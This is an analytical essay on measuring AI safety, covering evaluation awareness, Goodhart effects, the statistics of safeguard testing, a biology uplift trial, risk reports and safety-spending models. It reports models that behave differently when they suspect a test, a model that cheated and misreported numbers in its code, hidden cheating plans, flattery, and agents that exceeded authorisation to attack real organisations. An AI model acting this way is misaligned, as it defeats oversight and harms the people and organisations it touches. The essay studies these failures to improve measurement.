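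Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) avoided that limit in *EvalDetectBench* by asking models directly. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. They calculated how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. The weakest models scored 76%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89%. Newer models always did better than older ones from the same company. These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

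The newest system cards try to measure whether recognizing a test affects what a model does. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

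If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour could be very misleading. Suppose auditors find misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and the model behaved perfectly in the 43% where it was influenced by recognising the test. The rate in the remaining 57% would then be about 3.5%. If recognition instead made the model behave worse, the rate in the remaining transcripts would be below 2%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, suggests relying more on the transcripts without signs of recognition. That is sensible, but the interpretability tools may have missed some cases, and the scenarios the model didn't recognise as tests may differ from the rest in other ways.

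Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model, particularly cooperation with misuse. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Or wondering whether a request is a test may help it notice that something is wrong with the request, in which case suppression removes a useful habit. Suppression also increased cooperation with misuse in Mythos Preview, but the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. At least some of the improvement over those models therefore seems to be real.

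Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it is based on one added sentence in one environment.

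OpenAI found the reverse in a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The study tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with how they behaved in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Models that correctly guessed what the test was for succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but the study gives a good reason not to assume that evaluation awareness always raises a model's score.

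### When the score becomes the target

People also change what a score means when they start trying to raise it. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

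The regressional variant can occur even when nobody behaves badly. Picking the highest score also means picking a lucky one, as with the best of Chen and colleagues' repair attempts. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best honesty score, ten points above average. If real differences and random error contribute equally to the spread in scores, the developer should expect the released version to really be only about five points better than average.

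In the extremal variant, the score tracks the goal over the usual range but stops tracking it when someone pushes the score far beyond that range. For example, answers that users like are usually better than answers they dislike. But a strongly worded forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, traces GPT-4o's flattery to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If that account is right, OpenAI optimized a reasonable signal so far that flattering people became the best way to get more approval.

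The causal variant arises when someone changes the score without changing what normally produces it. A model that doesn't intend to cheat has no reason to write down a plan to cheat, so reasoning that contains no such plan is normally a good sign. But removing the plan from the text doesn't remove the intention that produced it. This seems to have happened when OpenAI trained a system not to state such plans and it learned to disguise them.

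In the adversarial variant, a person or system with a different goal exploits the measure. Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on most of peralice's benchmark, and when the automated graders did flag it, peralice at first thought they were wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Developers can exploit measures too, and Song and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time, partly to make this harder. The temptation to game a measure grows with the reward for a good score, especially if nobody rewards the work that the score leaves out.

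### Checks on a rising score

The simplest protection against misleading scores is a held-out test, which the people improving the model never see. Suppose a team raises its score from 60 to 90 on the test it works with but only from 60 to 70 on the held-out one. Then 20 of the 30 points gained were specific to the first test. Held-out tests work well for detecting gains that come from choosing a version that happened to score well, or from training on familiar questions. They do little about a weakness that both tests share. For example, a model that recognises one artificial scenario may well recognise the other.

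Researchers can estimate how much a test misses by planting failures for it to find, as in auditing games. If a test catches 40 of 100 planted failures and finds two failures per 1,000 ordinary conversations, the real rate may be nearer five per 1,000, provided real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones. Researchers can also score a dummy program that always refuses or always answers "unsafe". This takes almost no effort and would have immediately exposed the problem with R-Judge's main score.

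Developers can compare test results with behaviour after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI argues that evidence from real conversations is less vulnerable to models recognising a test. The company has also tried to predict behaviour before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examines types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of 11 cases, the simulation predicted the new rate better than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. Models also suspected a test about as often in the simulation as in real use. They can still detect a simulation, though. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models may notice inconsistencies in simulated responses from software tools, even when the conversations are real.

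Comparing scores with real use works for failures that occur often enough to count. It requires access to users' conversations, which outsiders rarely have, and it can't show how a model would behave in a situation that has never arisen.

A metric also needs a rule for when to stop treating it as a sign of progress. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that the model scored 99.78% on Anthropic's test of responses to clearly harmful requests, which leaves almost no room to improve. Its refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive topics was 0.23%, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Trying to raise the harmful-request score further could easily make these mistaken refusals more common. Anthropic could keep running the test to catch a sudden drop, but it would need harder attacks to learn whether the next model is safer.

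## How far can a reduction in risk be measured?

To show that a safeguard lowered risk, researchers would have to compare the harm that happens with and without it in otherwise similar conditions. Nobody has done this for catastrophic harm from AI, and developers have not agreed on a weaker test either. Researchers at GovAI write in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. Part of the difficulty is that serious failures are rare, so it takes a great many observations to estimate how often they happen.

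### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers attack a safeguard n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n. After 3,000 attacks without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million such attacks a year would succeed about 1,000 times.

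Showing that one safeguard is better than another takes far more trials. Suppose the old one fails once in 1,000 attempts and the new one once in 2,000. The number of trials needed for each is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The answer is about 47,000 trials of each safeguard, in which testers would expect about 47 failures of the old one and 24 of the new one. To show the same halving from a rate of one in a million, they would need 47 million trials of each.

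The formula counts independent trials. A program can easily send a chatbot 47,000 attacks, but if they are rewordings of 50 attacks, they amount to closer to 50 trials. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in 133 million exchanges that its contractors held without weapons filters. If each exchange is a trial, the upper bound is about one misuse in 44 million exchanges. But one person may hold thousands of exchanges, so it makes more sense to count the roughly 50,000 people, which raises the bound to 6 in 100,000 people. Even if Anthropic's search missed nothing and contractors are as likely to attempt misuse as anyone else, this result doesn't rule out 6,000 people trying to misuse the model among 100 million users.

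### A trial in a biology laboratory

A controlled trial provides the missing comparison by creating both conditions at once. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a group that could use the internet but no AI and a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no written method and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

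The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

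Most of the other measures favoured the AI group. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

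The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group.

The trial ran the models without their safety classifiers, so even a larger version would have measured the help that the classifiers are meant to block, not how well they block it. Measuring that would require a third group using the same models with the classifiers on. If AI doubled the success rate to 13.2% and the classifiers removed half the gain, detecting their effect would take nearly 1,500 people per group, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

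People who think the risk is low can point out that nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, even though the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials. Those who think it is high can reply that the interval allows for a large effect, the models are now more than a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined attacker might also get more out of a model than a student with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

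When Anthropic replaced its old policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which developers can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Karnofsky thinks this zone may be vast and that developers will spend a long time in it.

When a regulator's limit falls within a trial's interval, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.5 at most. The trial's interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial can't establish whether the models exceed that limit. Developers would therefore still need safeguards if they had to show first that their models stay below the limit, but the trial wouldn't justify requiring safeguards if the regulator had to show first that the models exceed it.

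### Turning a threat model into numbers

Where a trial is impractical, researchers can estimate the parts of a threat separately and multiply them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and several of the others work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In each model, the expected loss per year is

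attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To succeed, an attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. The model calculates the chance of success by multiplying together the chance of each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 gangs each attack 20 firms a year, for a total of 1,000 attempts. They get into 20% of the networks, spread successfully in half of those, and lock the firm's files in 80% of the networks where they spread. At $250,000 each, the 80 successful attacks cause a loss of $20 million. If AI raises the chance of getting in from 20% to 30%, the loss rises to $30 million. A safeguard that brings the chance back down to 22% would cut the loss to $22 million, removing four fifths of the increase due to AI.

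The real inputs are much harder to obtain. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI from case studies, threat data and expert review. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues defined the AI's skill by the hardest task it could complete on two hacking tests. For each factor and level of skill, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. A computer drew many random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model answer as five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible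 answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated loss. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The falls are also partly an artefact, because the model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attackers without AI. This removed the small chance of a very large loss, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

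The estimates are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. A minority of very high values largely determined the average of the human estimates, which lay above the middle half of their distribution. The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers and the amount of damage, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert estimated a value with AI at a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

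The models include estimates for attackers without AI, attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of the time, and attackers with AI that can complete every task on the two tests. They include none for attackers who face safeguards. The difference between the first two estimates is roughly the largest reduction in risk that blocking misuse could achieve. Finding how much of that difference a particular safeguard removes would require a further estimate.

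That further estimate could be more precise than the total. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, with independent errors. On a logarithmic scale the errors partly cancel, so the total could be off by a factor of 9 rather than 81. An estimate of $20 million would then have a range of about $2 million to $180 million. If a safeguard halved the loss, the range would become about $1 million to $90 million, which overlaps almost completely with the first. But if the safeguard changes only the chance of success, both estimates share the same errors in the other three factors, and dividing one estimate by the other cancels them. Researchers might therefore reasonably claim that a safeguard halves a risk without knowing how large the risk is.

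This works only if the safeguard doesn't change the other factors, but attackers blocked by one model can try another. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how models respond to dangerous biological questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of would-be attackers, but four fifths of those switch to an open-weight model that serves them equally well. The classifier then prevents only 19% of the harm.

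Risk is harder to measure for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that biology has no comparable record of past attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have not occurred. Their predictions on related questions have had mixed accuracy. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both predictions were too high.

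Experts have also been too cautious in forecasting AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Most expected such capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of leading virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Whether or not the fivefold increase is a good estimate, anyone who relied on the experts' dates would have applied it years too late.

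### How Anthropic reaches "very low"

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the risk in words. The February 2026 report covered four threats:

| Threat | Verdict | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible | Audits found no consistent dangerous goals, and the model seemed unable to deceive the auditors |
| AI automates research so quickly that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low | Claude Opus 4.6 seemed far from able to automate the work fully |
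| People with few resources make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Classifiers, bug bounties, and searches for jailbreaks in circulation |
| Better-resourced groups make new kinds of weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model seemed unable to give such groups significant help |

Anthropic's verdict on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 combines several kinds of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and what its training rewards gave it no reason to expect dangerous goals, and it also tested for them directly. Since a deceptive model could hide such goals from the tests, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is too unreliable on complex tasks, and too limited in reasoning it doesn't write down, to do so. Finally, it considers eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe and the monitoring that might stop each of them. The argument is sensible,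 but much of it depends on the model being too weak to deceive its testers, so it will become less convincing as models improve.

Verbal ratings are also too coarse to show whether safety work is reducing the risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". The rating for Opus 4.6 was the same, even though that model was more capable and the safeguards had changed. If the phrase covers anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the risk could have grown almost a hundredfold between the reports without changing the rating. Even a rough range of probabilities would let readers compare one report with the next.

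METR also reviewed the later reports and had access to unpublished material. In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the verdict but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A few weeks without incident can rule out common problems, because people use the model so often, but they are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If each week is one trial, five weeks without a disaster rule out only weekly probabilities above about 45%.

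METR's review of the section on automated research was more critical. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too broad and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it fully. It judged the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the verdict on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

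A verdict can therefore be right even if the published case for it is poor, and a careful argument can still reach the wrong verdict if it rests on a factual error. The February verdict on known weapons relied on classifiers that were not running on the contractor platforms. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next report, Anthropic revised that verdict retroactively after finding the gap. It also raised its rating for misalignment, the new name for the sabotage threat, from "very low" to "low".

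External reviewers depend largely on what a company knows about itself, so they might not have found the classifier gap. They can still catch weak reasoning, as METR did. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not.

Anthropic separately asks how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A single verdict would confuse these two questions. If dangerous open models are freely available, Anthropic's models may add little risk even when the total is high. A better classifier on Anthropic's models would then barely lower either the added risk or the total, but it would help much more if other developers adopted it too.

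### Counting incidents

In 2026, AI agents exceeded what their developers had authorised and attacked real organisations, including in three incidents during Anthropic's evaluations. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of the three occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic would therefore have counted no such incidents in early July, although at least one had already happened.

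The incidents are better evidence about whether misbehaviour gets detected than about the February verdict on sabotage. They don't prove that verdict wrong, because it concerned Opus 4.6 and earlier models, whereas newer models carried out the attacks, and none of the attacks was a catastrophe. But a company that argues it would have noticed serious misbehaviour has to explain why it took three months to notice these attacks. It should also give less weight to other periods in which it noticed nothing.

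A model can also do real damage because it wrongly believes it is in a test. The letter quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model recognised that this would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

The three incidents occurred among 141,006 occasions when models in these evaluations had unintended internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. With only three cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Anthropic would need to see the rate fall by much more than half to show that it had fixed the problem. The rate also applies only to evaluations of hacking ability, in which the models had instructions to attack something, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would attack someone while doing ordinary office work.

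The number of incidents can rise while models become safer. If a new model is half as likely to misbehave on each task but does ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents. The total still matters because it affects people outside the company, but researchers need the rate per task to know whether their methods work.

Better detection can also raise the number of recorded incidents while the true number falls. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year and notices 20% of them, then has 50 the next year and notices 80%. Its count doubles from 20 to 40, although the true number has halved. Conversely, a company could lower its count by looking less carefully.

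Disclosure affects public records in the same way. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is about the August Risk Report itself. If Anthropic had published less, the monitor would have had less to record. Ranking companies by their number of entries would therefore penalise the more open ones.

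Case studies of misuse also leave out undetected cases. Anthropic looks at how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. This can show what the attackers gained, but the sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, and those it missed may have been more skilled. Planted failures could help here too. A company could have its own staff stage harmless attacks, without warning the people who monitor for misuse, and count how many the monitors catch.

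## Can spending on safety research be tied to lower risk?

Suppose a developer could show that the risk from its models had halved in a year when it spent $100 million on safety research. It would still have to work out how much of the fall was due to the research.

To credit the research with lowering the hazard, the developer needs to know how much it spent, how much usable knowledge that money yields, how much the knowledge lowers the hazard, and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the $100 million produces four methods, each of which removes 10% of the remaining hazard. Together they remove 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If other developers would have published two of the four anyway, the spending removed only 19% of the hazard that would have been left without it.

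Comparing companies or years is a poor way to estimate how spending on safety research affects risk. A developer whose models are becoming more dangerous will probably spend more on safety, so the biggest spenders may also have the highest risks. In a naive comparison, safety research would then appear to increase risk.

### What developers spend

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how AI companies divide their compute. According to Anthropic's own figure, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work.

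Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Working out a theory of oversight on a whiteboard, for example, uses almost no compute. A single week may also not be typical, especially if a large experiment ran during it or just before or after it.

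The percentage also depends on whether it is measured against research compute or all compute. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that still held in July, the same safety work would be 6% of research compute but only 3.6% of all compute. Anthropic's filing for its share offering doesn't settle which total applies. In the passage Gan quotes, the company states that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

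In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable, because it measures compute, not money, and because "ethical use" is broader than safety. If they were comparable, Anthropic would need more than five times as much safety compute to reach a third of the same total, or almost eight times as much if it didn't cut compute for its other research.

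A minimum share is attractive because outsiders could check it without measuring risk. But it can't show how much risk the extra money would remove, and a company could reach a third partly by relabelling work it already does. OpenAI's 20% pledge was hard to check even without relabelling. Gan notes that signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to monitoring and independent audits, but that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

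Relabelling would be easy because much of the work has two uses. A developer that tests whether a model could help build a weapon also learns how capable the model is. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Running the weapons classifiers on customers' conversations also uses compute. A figure for research compute would probably leave this out because it is part of serving customers, even though the classifiers provide more protection than many research projects do. Gan points out that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

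### Fourteen things to track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking what happens as AI takes over more AI research. The metrics are meant to show whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

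| Source of the figures | What the developer would track |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; how AI, people and mixed teams compare on such tasks; the share of staged sabotage that oversight catches; misaligned behaviour in tests; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff's use of AI and the productivity they report; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
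| Operating records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, by how closely people checked it; incidents in which AI subverts real research |
| Company data | Researchers' numbers and performance; the distribution of compute; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do with and without human approval |

Few of these measure spending on safety. Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute mainly to detect a shift towards running AI systems inside the company. To track spending on safety, a developer would have to add a category for it and decide what belongs there. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate both the distribution of compute and the number of researchers from public sources. They suggest that companies report more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

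The comparisons between safety and capability research may be the most useful for judging spending. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies compare AI's performance on both kinds of task and ask staff in different teams how much faster AI makes them. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. Suppose AI tools double what each dollar achieves in capability research but raise it by only 20% in safety research. If a developer kept spending 6% of its research budget on safety, safety's share of its research output would fall below 4%.

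### How much would be worth spending?

Even perfect accounts would show only the cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) uses the value of about $10 million per life that American government agencies apply when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Jones gets this result without placing any value on future generations.

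What people would pay to be rid of a risk is different from what they should spend, because the spending may not work. Jones writes the risk that remains after spending x as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction that money could remove, and α describes how effective the money is. In his baseline, AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and half of that risk is removable. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part.

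The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output, or about $13,400 per person, every year for ten years. This spending adds up to 1.58 years of output and leaves 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk, so the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones chose the value for effectiveness as an assumption, and changing it changes the answer enormously:

| Share of the removable risk that one year's output would remove | Best annual spending, share of output |
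|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 10% | Nothing |

The best amount is lower at 80% than at 50% because less money is needed. At 10%, even the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth its cost. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% of output in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they shouldn't be read as a 65% chance that safety spending is worthwhile.

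Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk from AI, even on the low estimate attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payments would remove all of the risk. If they removed only a tenth of it, society should be willing to pay far less. The world may spend too little on safety research, but the calculation can't establish that without evidence of how much the research reduces risk.

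### A stock of safety knowledge

Gan's model is closer to the decisions that AI companies face. In it, a single developer starts by putting 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. A regulator can change the split. The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of the AI.

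Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and every later hazard is multiplied by e^(−S). The stock grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety and σ is the knowledge gained in a month when that share is 5%. Half of the learning needs no compute of its own, since developers learn some things just by studying the models they already run. The square root gives the other half diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%, and tripling it speeds up learning by about 37%.

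Gan sets σ at 0.086, so a month of work at the original share lowers all later hazards by about 8%, and eight months halves them. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

If the regulator doesn't change the split, P is 75%. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers P to about 58%. For the same loss to customers, the regulator can lower P further by acting early. The best such policy Gan found lowers it to 51%. That policy gives more than a third of compute to safety at first, then reduces the share to 5% by the time AI has covered half the distance to the endpoint. Acting early helps because safety knowledge gained early reduces risk in all the months that follow. Customers also lose less early on, because the models are weaker and the developer has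 fewer chips. Over the whole period, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service.

Many people would regard 75% as far too high, so Gan repeats the calculation starting from 25%. The same kind of policy lowers that to 14%. One fall is 24 percentage points and the other 11, but they are the same result in terms of H:

| Starting risk | H before | H after | Risk after | Fall in H |
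|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.713 | 51% | 49% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.148 | 14% | 49% |

The agreement isn't a second piece of evidence, because Gan produced the lower-risk version by reducing every hazard by the same proportion and leaving the productivity of safety research unchanged.

He mainly asks who should give up the compute. Taking it from capability research slows progress, so knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for the best models, and for the chips that capability research will eventually free up. In the baseline, taking the compute from customers sacrifices less if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

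This threshold stays the same whether the starting risk is 75%, 25% or 5%, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on a policy. It depends more on how the developer divides its compute at the start. If capability research takes more than 64%, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking compute from customers, however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan takes this to favour slowing capability research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

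### Where the productivity figure comes from

Everything the model implies about the benefits of research depends on σ, and Gan has no data to estimate it from. He instead infers it from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In a worked example, the group put the risk of losing control at 75% if development continued at full speed and at 40% under a much stricter safety regime. Gan treats the stricter regime as an initial 12-month pause during which safety research continues, and finds the value of σ that would make the pause this effective.

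A fall from 75% to 40% means that H drops from 1.386 to 0.511, or 37% of its original value. If the pause itself carried no risk, a year of safety research would have to account for the entire fall:

e^(−12σ) = 0.37, so σ ≈ 0.083

Allowing for a little risk during the pause raises this to 0.086. Gan chose a value at which safety research works, so the model can't show that it does. He writes that his numbers follow from the example's judgements and "are not estimates". People who accept those judgements can still use the numbers to compare policies.

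Gan also tried other values of σ while keeping the underlying danger the same. The table shows how much H falls when the safety share rises from 5% to a constant 14.5%. These falls follow from his probabilities.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at 5% | Risk at 14.5% | Fall in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
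| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes, nearly tripling its compute hardly changes the outcome. Lower productivity can also change which source of that compute is better. When productivity is below about a sixth of the baseline, taking compute from capability research lowers the hazard less than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress then mostly prolongs the danger.

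One of Chan and colleagues' metrics could replace the assumption with an estimate, at least for one kind of harm. Suppose a developer stages attempts at sabotage, and better monitoring reduces the share that goes undetected from 40% to 20%. If real sabotage is as easy to catch as the staged kind, the hazard from sabotage on those systems has halved. In Gan's units, S has risen by 0.69, about what he assumes eight months of safety research would achieve. Dividing that by the cost of the improvement would give the increase in S per dollar.

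Most research costs can't be tied to a change in risk. For example, Wen and colleagues' agents cost $18,000 and improved a score on two small models, but they produced no measurable change in a production model that could be used to estimate a change in risk.

### When developers use the gain to move faster

Gan's developer has no aims of its own and follows whatever split the regulator sets, but real developers compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models racing developers who buy compute and split it between safety and performance. Such a developer has a reason to use some of the benefit of safety research to improve performance. If a discovery lets it reach the same level of safety with half as much compute for safety, it can use the other half for performance.

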